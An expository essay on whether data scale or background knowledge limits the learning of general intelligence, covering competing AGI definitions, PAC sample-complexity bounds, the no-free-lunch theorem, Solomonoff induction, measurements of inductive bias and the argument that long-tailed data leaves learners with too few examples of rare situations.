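# Data scale and background knowledge as limits on learning general intelligence

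## Data, background knowledge and general intelligence

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn abilities from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. How well a program learns depends on the examples and on the background knowledge it starts with. Researchers disagree about which of these now holds back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind.

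### Learning from examples

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, which researchers call parameters. Suppose an estate agent wants to predict the price of a flat from its floor area. The simplest model is a straight line,

price = w × area + b,

with two parameters, w and b. Training starts from arbitrary values. The training program takes a past sale, computes the price that the line predicts for it, measures the error, and nudges w and b in whichever direction makes the error smaller. It repeats this over all the sales, many times, until the error stops falling. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in broadly the same way with billions of parameters or more. Their examples come from ordinary text. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next (a token is a unit of text, on average a little shorter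 than a word), and training raises the probability of the one that actually did.

Low error on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones. A program that stored every past sale would make no errors on those sales but would be useless for a flat that came onto the market tomorrow. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the model on them. Good performance on cases outside the training data is called generalisation. Its opposite is overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its examples, such as a seller in a hurry or a typing mistake in the records, and then fails in use. Such failures often surprise developers, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which describes the latest in the foundation's series of tests for AI.

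New cases vary in how closely they resemble the training examples. Another flat in the same city resembles them closely, but a farmhouse abroad does so much less. If the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, a good score on them does not show that the model will do well on the farmhouse.

### What the learner brings

A child who is told that a zebra is an animal and shown one will recognise the next zebra. One example is enough because the child already knows that animals come in kinds, that members of a kind look alike, and that the weather that day is irrelevant. Without this knowledge, a learner could take "zebra" to mean stripes, grass, this one individual, or anything that stands still in the sun, and would need many more examples to rule these out. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Schulz, who researches children's learning,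 likens the gap between the data behind the language model GPT-4 and the data a child receives to the gap between the population of Tokyo and the number of people in one room.

Background knowledge is whatever a learner brings to a task besides that task's own examples. It may be innate, built in by an engineer, or learned earlier, like most of what the child knows about animals. A prior is background knowledge expressed as a weighting of the possible answers before the learner sees any examples. The child who hears that a zebra is an animal puts nearly all the weight on meanings that pick out a kind of animal, and almost none on "stripes".

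Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some answers over others that fit the data equally well. If three sales lie on a straight line, infinitely many wavy curves also pass through them. The estate agent's formula cannot express a curve, so training produces the line even without any facts about property. The bias here comes from the shape of the formula, but it can also come from the training procedure or a prior.

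No learner can learn without some inductive bias. The "no free lunch" theorem, a 1990s result on search and optimisation, implies that all methods perform equally well on average over every conceivable problem, so a method can beat chance only by suiting the problems it meets. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) concludes from this that learning from data requires assumptions about the data, and that people can learn so widely because of the assumptions they are born with. A prior that fits the problem reduces the number of examples a learner needs, while a misleading one increases it.

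### Two meanings of general intelligence

General intelligence can be understood as broad competence, meaning that a system performs well across the range of things people can do, however it acquired the ability. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide it into ten domains, taken from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, and give each a tenth of the score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose testing a system on ten faculties and reporting what share of a representative sample of adults it outperforms on each. They deliberately assess what a system can do, not how it does it.

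The other understanding is that general intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills. Chollet, who wrote his paper as a researcher at Google and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measurement must account for the system's priors, its experience, and the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the new situations are from anything in that experience. He counts all background knowledge as priors, including rules that an engineer wrote. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they did not know about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

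The formal version of the definition separates the learner from the skill. An "intelligent system" goes through a training phase, in which it receives situations and feedback, and produces a "skill program". The skill program then faces new situations in an evaluation phase. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training algorithm belongs to the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. Chollet measures the quantities involved by the length of the computer programs that would express them. In simplified form, a system that reaches the required skill on a task earns a score of the shape

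generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and its intelligence is the average over the tasks in scope, with a weight for the value of each. A system that needed a great deal of help, of either sort, scores low even if it performs superbly.

The two meanings overlap, since the DeepMind scheme includes learning, and Hendrycks and colleagues include the ability to store new information. But in these lists learning is only one of ten abilities, while Chollet defines intelligence entirely in terms of it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sorting the published definitions into those about learning to do tasks and those about already being able to do them.

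The choice of definition can decide whether AGI already exists. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argue that it does, because current language models have the breadth and depth of competence that people credit to one another. In their view, which Erika Johnson summarises for the university, speed and efficiency may result from general intelligence but do not define it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a similar claim against the main families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and found that only the performance-based family supported it. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it. Efficiency does not settle the question either. ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human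 can. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's newest test, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does not call the model AGI.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as "general". Goldfeder and colleagues object to applying the word even to people, and point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, is weak beside an ordinary chess program. Chollet agrees that human abilities are specialised (people cope badly with four-dimensional space, for instance), so he limits his scope to the range of human tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replies that the brain is extremely general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. For anyone who thinks data is the limit, having enough of it is a large assumption.

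Which meaning is more useful depends on the purpose. A hospital that buys a program to read scans has no reason to care how much data it was trained on, and Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the task is the goal. Efficiency matters once a system has to handle situations that its makers did not foresee. Chollet's best-known argument is that efficiency is also harder to fake.

### Buying skill

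In people, skill is good evidence of general ability. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because their makers can give them a skill without a general ability to learn.

One way is to supply knowledge. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell described chess as a task that involves planning, complex perception and several varieties of learning, and many in the field expected that a program would need those abilities to beat the best players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without them. Its builders had learned how to make a chess program, but neither the program nor the know-how carried over to anything except similar board games. In Chollet's view, the intelligence in such cases belongs to the engineers, and the program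 is only the result of their thinking.

Data can also raise a program's skill without improving its ability to generalise. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. Faced with a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and plays its move. The designers can generate as many situations as they like, so they can bring the program to any level of play they want. Its ability to generalise stays the same, because that depends on the rule for judging similarity, which new entries don't change. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

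The argument shows that skill at a task the developers knew in advance is weak evidence of general ability. It does not show that training on huge amounts of data never produces general ability, and Chollet leaves that possibility open. Data can substitute for general ability only where it can densely cover the possible situations. This is easy with a game simulator but not with driving, and Chollet cites a finding that 30 million driving situations were too few for a model to learn to drive by plain imitation. Competence across a very wide range of tasks, many of them unforeseen, is therefore better evidence than competence at one, because no developer could have prepared for all of them. This supports defining general intelligence as broad competence. Sceptics reply, as *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) does, that a large enough collection of narrow abilities can come close to meeting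 such a definition while missing what it was meant to capture.

In 2019 Chollet also thought that the deep-learning models of the day worked much like the lookup table. The foundation he co-founded has since moved away from that view. *ARC-AGI-3* credits recent reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, with some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but maintains that developers can still produce skill at a test through large amounts of training. They can have a model invent puzzles like those in the test, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this until millions of puzzles cover the range the test draws on. In support, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3, given puzzles as bare grids of numbers, correctly used the number-to-colour code from the foundation's own tests, although the prompt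 never mentioned it. This is good evidence that such puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from them.

### When one input is the limit

Economists call an input a binding constraint when only more of that input would raise output. If a bakery has flour for 500 loaves a day and an oven that can bake 300, more flour would not raise output, so the oven is the binding constraint. If the baker installs a second oven of the same size, output rises to 500 loaves and flour becomes the binding constraint.

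Data and background knowledge fit this picture only in part. Flour cannot replace an oven, but background knowledge can replace examples, as the zebra case shows, and examples can replace background knowledge up to a point. When two inputs can replace each other, more of either may help, and neither is strictly a binding constraint. Calling background knowledge *the* binding constraint on general intelligence is therefore a strong claim, since it implies that more data would achieve little or nothing. A weaker and more common claim is that extra effort on background knowledge now does more good than the same effort on data.

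Whether data or background knowledge limits the learning of general intelligence may depend on what general intelligence means. If it means broad competence, anything that raises performance counts, whether data or knowledge. On Chollet's measure, extra examples and extra rules about a task both enlarge the denominator, so neither is a route to a high score. A better way of turning experience into skill does raise the score, and Chollet counts knowledge about how to learn, such as an expectation that the world has causes and that its parts have parts, as intelligence itself. Of two researchers who say that machines need better background knowledge, one may therefore want more facts about the world and the other a better learner.

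The limit may also depend on the task. In a game that a computer can simulate, examples are easy to generate, and the limit is more likely to be compute, the amount of calculation available to developers. For a self-driving car, it may be examples of rare events. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that today's models can automate work in programming and mathematics where their general training already covers the field and a program can check each answer exactly. The limit there may therefore be what the training covers or whether such a check exists.

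Forecasters need different methods depending on whether the limit is data or the way systems learn. If data is the limit, they can extrapolate from spending and the supply of examples. If a better way to learn is missing, the date depends on research that nobody can schedule, and *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency among the problems of that kind. The evidence is also easy to misread. A teenager may learn to drive with 30 hours of practice, while the self-driving company Waymo trains on vastly more, but a commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concedes that this comparison is unfair because the teenager has a lifetime of other experience.

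## How prior knowledge reduces the data needed

A child who already knows that animals come in kinds can learn the word "zebra" from one example. For simple learners, mathematicians can calculate how many examples a piece of background knowledge saves. They treat the knowledge as a limit on the hypothesis space, the set of answers the learner can consider. The learner then needs examples to rule out only the wrong answers that remain.

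### Counting the possible rules

Suppose the estate agent now wants to predict whether a flat will sell within a month. The records hold 20 yes/no facts about each past flat, such as whether it had a balcony or stood on a main road. Suppose also, unrealistically, that some exact rule about these facts decides which flats sell. The learner starts with a finite list of possible rules, removes every rule that is wrong about any past flat, and picks one of the rest.

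A bad rule may fit the records by luck. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, describe how Schapire demonstrated this to a class at Princeton. Each student wrote down a 0 or a 1 for every whole number from 1 to 30, and Schapire compared their answers with a list of correct labels. The student who did best on the first ten numbers got 20% of them wrong, but 40% of the next ten. Schapire had produced the correct labels by tossing coins, so there was no pattern to learn. In a larger class, someone would probably have matched the first ten even better and could still have expected to get half of the others wrong.

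A theorem limits this danger. If the number of examples is at least

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rule will be wrong about no more than a fraction ε of new flats. Here |H| is the number of rules in the hypothesis space. The symbol ε (epsilon) is the error rate that the agent will tolerate, and δ (delta) is the risk that the agent accepts of ending up with a worse rule because the sample was unlucky. The natural logarithm, ln, grows very slowly, so squaring the number of rules only doubles ln|H|. Blumer and colleagues published the theorem in 1987, according to lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

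*Machine Learning (CSE 446)* (Smith, 2017) gives the proof. A rule is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule is right about a randomly chosen flat with probability at most 1 − ε, so it is right about m independent flats with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). For example, a rule that is wrong about 5% of flats has a 0.6% chance of fitting 100 past sales. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m records is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

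The theorem assumes that the true rule is on the list, that the records contain no mistakes, and that new flats come from the same source as the old ones. It holds for any such source, including the worst case, so learners often need fewer examples than the theorem's bound.

### Twenty yes/no facts

Suppose the agent accepts a 5% error rate and a 5% risk of failure (ε = δ = 0.05). An agent who knows nothing about what sells flats has to consider every possible rule. Twenty yes/no facts can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways, and a rule can assign yes or no to each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. The formula then gives about 14.5 million examples, almost 14 times the number of possible combinations.

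The figure is so high partly because the formula is cautious and partly because flats arrive at random, so combinations repeat. If all combinations are equally common, a learner that memorises the flats in the records and tosses a coin for the rest needs about 2.4 million sales to reach 5% error, by which point it has seen nine combinations in ten. Without any assumption about the rule, one flat carries no information about a different one.

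Now suppose the agent knows that the rule is a list of requirements joined by "and", such as "has a balcony and is not on a main road". As Vempala (2023) explains in *PAC Learning*, such a rule can require each fact, require its absence, or ignore it. That leaves 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion, and the formula gives about 500 examples. If a colleague can also name the five facts that matter, only 3^5 = 243 rules remain and about 170 examples are enough. If the colleague knows that at most five facts matter, but not which ones, about 584,000 rules remain and the agent needs about 325 examples.

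The same sums are easier to compare in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question, and singling out one rule from the list takes log₂|H| bits. Each bit the learner still lacks requires at most 0.69/ε examples, or about 14 at an error rate of 5%. Requiring 95% confidence adds 60 examples in every case.

| What the agent knows | Possible rules | Bits still to learn | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
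| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 14.5 million |
| It is an "and" rule | 3.5 billion | 31.7 | 500 |
| It is an "and" rule with at most five facts | 584,000 | 19.2 | 325 |
| It is an "and" rule about five named facts | 243 | 7.9 | 170 |

Knowing that the rule is an "and" rule provides more than a million bits of information, and naming the five facts provides another 24. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, measured inductive bias in this way for restrictions including the one to "and" rules, and used the measurements to design learning algorithms.

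### When the assumption is wrong

Suppose a flat sells exactly when it has a balcony *or* a garden. No "and" rule can express this. If half of all flats have a balcony and half have a garden, independently, then even the best "and" rule is wrong about a quarter of flats, however many sales the learner sees. "Every flat sells" is wrong about the quarter with neither, and "flats with a balcony sell" is wrong about the quarter with only a garden.

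*The Role of Prior Information and Computational Power in Machine Learning* (Marcondes, Simonis and Barrera, 2022) divides a learner's avoidable error into two parts. The approximation error is the gap between the best possible rule and the best rule in the hypothesis space, and the estimation error is the gap between that rule and the one the learner picked. More data reduces only the estimation error. Statisticians call the conflict between the two errors the bias-variance tradeoff, because a narrow space biases the result and a wide one lets it vary more with the sample.

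Whether a restriction helps depends on the amount of data. After 500 sales, a learner that considers every rule has seen fewer than one combination in 2,000, so it guesses on nearly all new flats and gets about half of them wrong. A learner restricted to "and" rules can get close to its lowest possible error rate, a quarter, with at most a few thousand sales. The unrestricted learner needs about 730,000 sales to match that rate, but it then keeps improving.

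If the restriction is too tight, the agent can at least discover this, because once there are enough records, no "and" rule fits them all. A better hypothesis space need not be bigger. Smith also counts decision trees, which test one yes/no fact after another. With 20 facts there are only 128,000 trees that make at most two tests in a row, and one of them checks for a balcony and then, if there is none, for a garden. The formula gives 295 examples for these trees, fewer than for the "and" rules.

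Most models in use have parameters that can take any value in a range, so the number of possible rules is infinite and the formula no longer applies. Theorists then replace ln|H| with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the space can label in every possible way. Marcondes and colleagues explain that enough data will make the estimation error arbitrarily small if the VC dimension is finite, but no amount guarantees this if it is infinite. By this measure, very large neural networks should need far more data than they get, a puzzle related to the evidence on overfitting.

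### No free lunch

Narrowing the hypothesis space can save data, but by the no-free-lunch theorem, no single way of narrowing it suits every problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version of this theorem by counting. Suppose the agent has records of 500 different combinations of facts and whether each led to a sale. An enormous number of rules fit all 500 records. For any combination not in the records, exactly half of these rules predict a sale. If every rule was equally likely at the start, the records therefore give no information about the next new combination, whatever learning method the agent uses.

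Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps round after 18, like a 19-hour clock. A function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three examples, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for what 0 becomes. Most people guess 0, because the function seems to leave every number unchanged, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits the examples and turns 0 into 9.

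The finite-hypothesis bound gives no reason to prefer the function that leaves numbers unchanged over the cubic. The first belongs to a family of 361 straight-line functions, and the second to a family of 361 cubics that share the same first two terms. Because the families are equally small, the bound gives the same number of examples for each, and it works only if the learner chose the right family. Choosing the straight-line family because it feels natural already relies on prior knowledge. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces this point to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell, who argued that the examples alone are never enough to select one generalisation from all those that agree with them.

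Ebtekar and colleagues show, by the same counting, that learners cannot acquire good assumptions from earlier problems if every sequence of problems is equally likely. Solving a hundred problems would then reveal nothing about the next. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution, in which each creature carries a fixed function and dies when it gives the wrong answer to the day's test. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all possible functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can strengthen a useful bias only if the first population already leans towards it. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the first population in nature probably did, because molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

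The theorem averages over all conceivable problems, and nearly all of them are noise, so it does not prove that general learners are impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise using compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a file of random bits, the chance that some program is at least 20 bits shorter than the file is less than one in 500,000. Real-world files compress well. The theorem therefore describes learning in a world without patterns, where nobody could learn anything. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) argues that a standard version of the theorem also relies on all inputs being equally common, and no longer holds once some are known to be much more common than others.

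People on both sides of the argument over AGI have invoked the theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues use it against definitions that demand true generality, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports. Hassabis accepts that it constrains any practical, finite system, but according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, he says LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis's position is more convincing, because a system that learned everything people can learn would be general in the sense that most people care about, even if it failed on patternless data.

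The theorem also doesn't help prove that AGI is out of reach. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) reviews attempted proofs and objects that every real learner has a particular inductive bias, which may suit the task even where a blind search would be hopeless. The paper also concedes that we may never find a bias that suits AGI.

### A preference for short programs

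In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer could produce. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations. The learner predicts by taking a weighted average over all the programs that agree with the data so far. A very short program can print "01" a million times, so after a few repetitions of "01" the learner is nearly certain of the next digit.

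A preference of this kind also rescues the bound when the number of rules is infinite. In the original proof, every rule has an equal share of the accepted risk δ. If each rule instead gets a share in proportion to its weight, a learner that picks the shortest rule that fits will need at most

(L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, where L is the length of the true rule in bits. At 5% error and 5% risk, a 100-bit rule needs at most about 1,450 examples, however many other rules exist. Goldblum and colleagues use a similar bound that also allows for mistakes on the training data. In all these cases the amount of data depends on how long it takes to describe the answer.

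Solomonoff's method has a stronger guarantee. If loss is measured in bits, a predictor loses one bit when it gives a probability of one half to what actually happens. Over any sequence, however long, the method's total loss exceeds that of any other program by at most that program's length L in bits, plus a small constant. The method combines the predictions of all programs, including that one, so it gives the sequence at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the program gives it. Taking logarithms turns this factor into L bits. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the data.

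Solomonoff's method requires unlimited computation. To count the programs' votes exactly, a computer would have to know which programs will ever produce a matching output, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can find this out. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a simpler argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of binary digits by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next digit that it considers no more likely than the other. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it, so no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce.

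The prior also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, which stops mattering once there is enough data, but Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence the difference can be arbitrarily large. Any learner that runs on a computer also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method in some language. He concludes that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's method is almost empty, and that researchers would do better to ask which assumptions their learners make and when those assumptions hold. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise treats a preference for simplicity as a substantive assumption about the world. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but then an explanation of that success cannot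 assume that the world is simple.

Ebtekar and colleagues have an answer to the problem of language. (One of the three, Hutter, has long championed Solomonoff's method.) They measure the length of a program that can look things up in all the information the learner already has. Spelling out the text of *Hamlet* takes a long program, but a learner with a copy needs only a short instruction to fetch it. They prove that another predictor can do much better than this version of Solomonoff's method only if that predictor's code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. This doesn't make the method easier to run, but it shows how background knowledge helps. What a learner already knows shortens the description of what it has yet to learn, and with a shorter description it needs fewer examples. The child's knowledge of animals helps in this way, because "the kind of animal in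 front of me" is a short description only for someone who already has the idea of a kind.

### Measuring the knowledge a task demands

For real tasks, nobody can count the rules or find the shortest program, but Boopathy, Liu and colleagues at MIT have tried to estimate how much inductive bias some of these tasks require. Their 2023 paper, *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, builds on Chollet's idea of generalisation difficulty. They ask what fraction of all the models that fit the training data also do well on new cases. The required bias is the number of bits needed to pick out those models. If one model in 1,000 does well, the task requires about 10 bits.

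Their hypothesis space contains every function that does not fluctuate too rapidly. They calculate an upper limit on the bias with a formula in which the bias grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the inputs can vary. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, replaced the upper limit with an estimate from samples. They generated many models that had learned from the same training data, measured each model's error on new cases, fitted a curve to these errors, and used the curve to estimate how rarely a model would reach the target. They did this for two hypothesis spaces, a very broad family of smooth functions known as a kernel space and the set of functions that a nine-layer neural network arrives at after training from different random starting points.

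| Task | Upper limit, 2023 (bits) | Estimate among smooth functions, 2024 (bits) | Estimate among neural networks, 2024 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (inverted pendulum) | 4.4 × 10^9 | 29 | 1.0 |
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 × 10^16 | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| Sorting small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 3.4 × 10^32 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Sorting photographs into many classes (ImageNet) | about 10^41 | not estimated | not estimated |
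| Recognising unfamiliar written characters from one example each (Omniglot) | 1.8 × 10^145 | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The two studies set up the pole and character tasks slightly differently, but these differences are minor compared with the gap between their results. The 2023 figures are not realistic amounts of information. No physical object could hold 10^145 bits, and Boopathy and colleagues say they did not design the measure to be precise. The measure also barely distinguishes good models from bad ones. On ImageNet, a simple linear model supplied 2.06 × 10^41 bits by this measure and a large modern network supplied 2.46 × 10^41. The 2024 estimates are far more believable, although they rely on extending a fitted curve to models so rare that the sample may contain none.

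The order of the tasks is the most reliable result because it is the same in every column. Omniglot is the hardest task although its drawings are simple, because the learner gets one example of each character and has to know in advance how characters vary. The difference between the last two columns is the amount of bias that comes from choosing a neural network. For the small photographs it is more than 2,300 bits, and the group concludes that this choice matters more than the details of a network's design. Omniglot is an exception, since an ordinary network supplies only about 930 of the 2,857 bits. Methods designed to learn from a few examples supplied between 1,400 and 2,500 bits in the neural-network space. These methods have built-in knowledge that a new image relates to its label as the example images relate to theirs.

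Boopathy and colleagues also reported in 2023 that raising the amount of ImageNet training data by many orders of magnitude hardly lowered the bias required, and inferred that data contributes little compared with bias. This result depends on the hypothesis space, which weakens its support for the view that background knowledge is the limit. Where almost any smooth function is possible, an example gives information only about inputs very close to it. With a narrower space, each example would give more information.

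### How specific the knowledge must be

In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue from learning theory that learning with limited data and time requires a restricted hypothesis space. They know of no method that can learn every computable language or function without infeasible amounts of data and time. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi describe a learner that can acquire any computable language from examples of its sentences, but it has to perform calculations that no computer can carry out. It is also guaranteed to succeed only when a computable process generated the examples.

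Kodner and colleagues take this as support for the theory that children are born with constraints on the grammars they consider. They deny that the success of language models counts against the theory, because the models have biases too. As evidence they cite an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that two rules could explain, one based on hierarchical structure and the other on word order alone. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and one other design inferred the hierarchical rule. Two others inferred the word-order rule.

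The mathematics supports the claim that a learner with little data needs strong constraints, but it does not show that those constraints must be innate or about language. Knowledge from earlier learning narrows the hypothesis space just as well, and the size of the genome limits how much can be innate.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that one very general constraint, a preference for simple solutions, helps learning a great deal because most real data share the same kind of structure. They arranged records such as airline delays and advertisement clicks as images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks still learned, and the simplicity of their solutions was enough to account for most of their accuracy on new cases. The researchers also found that the language model GPT-3 strongly favors number sequences that a short formula can generate, and that an untrained network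 of the same type favors them too. They recommend a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions, which they expect to work for both small and large datasets.

Both camps accept that learning needs a bias, but they disagree about how specific it has to be. Recent history shows that a general bias is enough when data is plentiful. Engineers used to design separate methods for vision, speech and language, and transformers have now taken over most of this work with much less built-in structure. But datasets grew enormously over the same years, and a learner with more data can manage with a weaker bias, as the unrestricted estate agent could after 730,000 sales. The trend therefore doesn't show whether a general bias is enough when data is scarce.

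A preference for simplicity also helps less when the thing to be learned is complex. To reach 5% error, a learner needs at most about 1,450 examples for a rule that takes 100 bits to state, and at most about 14 billion for one that takes a billion bits. Natural data may be highly compressible and still need a very long description. Nobody knows how long the shortest description of general intelligence is, or how much of it a learner could draw from what it already knows.

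## The argument that learning faces a double bind

A learner with weak background knowledge needs a great many examples, and a general learner will often have only a few. Critics of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, have argued from this that more data will never be enough. The argument describes a double bind, a situation in which each way out of one trouble leads into another:

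1. A general learner meets many situations of which it has few examples.
2. With few examples and weak priors, it overfits.
3. Gathering enough examples of every situation would take more compute than anyone can afford.
4. Each cure makes the other trouble worse. More data raises the cost, and less data leaves even fewer examples of each situation.
5. Background knowledge is therefore the only way out.

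The numbered argument combines claims that several writers have made separately. No single author appears to have set out all five steps or called them a double bind.

### How critics have put it

The argument resembles the earlier bias-variance tradeoff, which Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). They argued that faster computers do not help because the shortage is of examples, and that the right assumptions to build in are hard to find. They concluded that how a learner represents the world is a bigger challenge than how it learns. Their dilemma is a choice between weak assumptions and wrong ones, whereas the double bind also involves the cost of data.

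In *Deep Learning*, a critique from 2018, Marcus accepts that there might be little need for any other method if data and compute were infinite, but he objects that data are never infinite. He defines a "schmister" as a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this can immediately work out whether a friend has one, but the networks of the time could not learn from a definition and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. Marcus also complains that researchers deliberately kept prior knowledge out of their systems. One system learned about falling towers of blocks from images alone, although physicists have known the laws of motion for centuries. Today's chatbots handle a new word like "schmister" easily, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. The example therefore no longer counts against neural networks, though it still shows how useful prior knowledge is.

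Świechowski (2022), in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues most directly that learning general intelligence would take too much data and training. People can learn a virtually unlimited number of tasks, and nobody could collect a large dataset for each one. Even with the data, a long training run for every new task would be hopelessly inefficient. This argument assumes that each task needs its own run, but developers now train one model on text about a huge range of subjects and use it for many tasks. The objection therefore has to be that a single run covering everything would take too many resources, which is harder to show.

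Saba argues in *Did We Just Replace the 'Knowledge Bottleneck' With a 'Data Bottleneck'?* that the move from hand-written rules to learning from data brought no net gain. Early AI programs always needed more rules, so in the 1990s researchers turned to programs that find the rules in data. Saba objects that data scientists now spend more than half their time preparing data, and almost 80% by some estimates. These figures show that preparing data takes a lot of labour, but they don't measure whether the results improved, and the later success of transformers suggests that they did.

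*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, lists skills for which there is hardly any data. Nearly all psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, important negotiations happen behind closed doors, and few if any videos show how to use an obscure factory tool. Data also goes out of date. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the top league after 60,000 years' worth of play, but its win rate there eventually stopped rising. Some leading players suspect this was because its few opponents played it often enough to learn how to beat it.

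### A vast total and few examples of each situation

The argument is that there is both too much data and too little. These claims are compatible because the total amount of data can be vast while the number of examples of any one situation is small.

Suppose that the world contains a billion facts and that a training set mentions them 100 billion times in all, an average of 100 mentions each. Suppose also that mentions are proportional to 1/rank, so that the second commonest fact gets half as many as the commonest, the third gets a third as many, and so on. Words in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law. The number of mentions of the commonest fact is the total divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000,000, which is about 21.3:

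100 billion ÷ 21.3 ≈ 4.7 billion.

The rarest fact gets a billionth of that, or fewer than five mentions. More than half of all facts get fewer than ten, while the thousand most common facts take up over a third of the training set.

If the learner needs 100 mentions of every fact and the developer gathers more text from the same sources, the training set has to grow 21-fold, to 2.1 trillion mentions. The most common fact alone would then have 100 billion mentions, as many as the whole set had before, and the developer would pay to process all of them. The developer could instead cut every fact down to the number of mentions that the rarest one has, which would balance the set but discard 95% of its contents. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025), a thesis about training with uneven data, raises this objection to balancing and notes that natural collections, including those used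 in face recognition and medical imaging, have most of their samples in a few common classes.

The original 100 billion mentions would have been exactly enough if they had been spread evenly. The problem is therefore partly the mix of data, and a developer who knew which facts were rare could look for more mentions of them. Five mentions may also be plenty for a learner that can store a fact after reading it once. The shortage matters more for skills, where each new case differs from the last.

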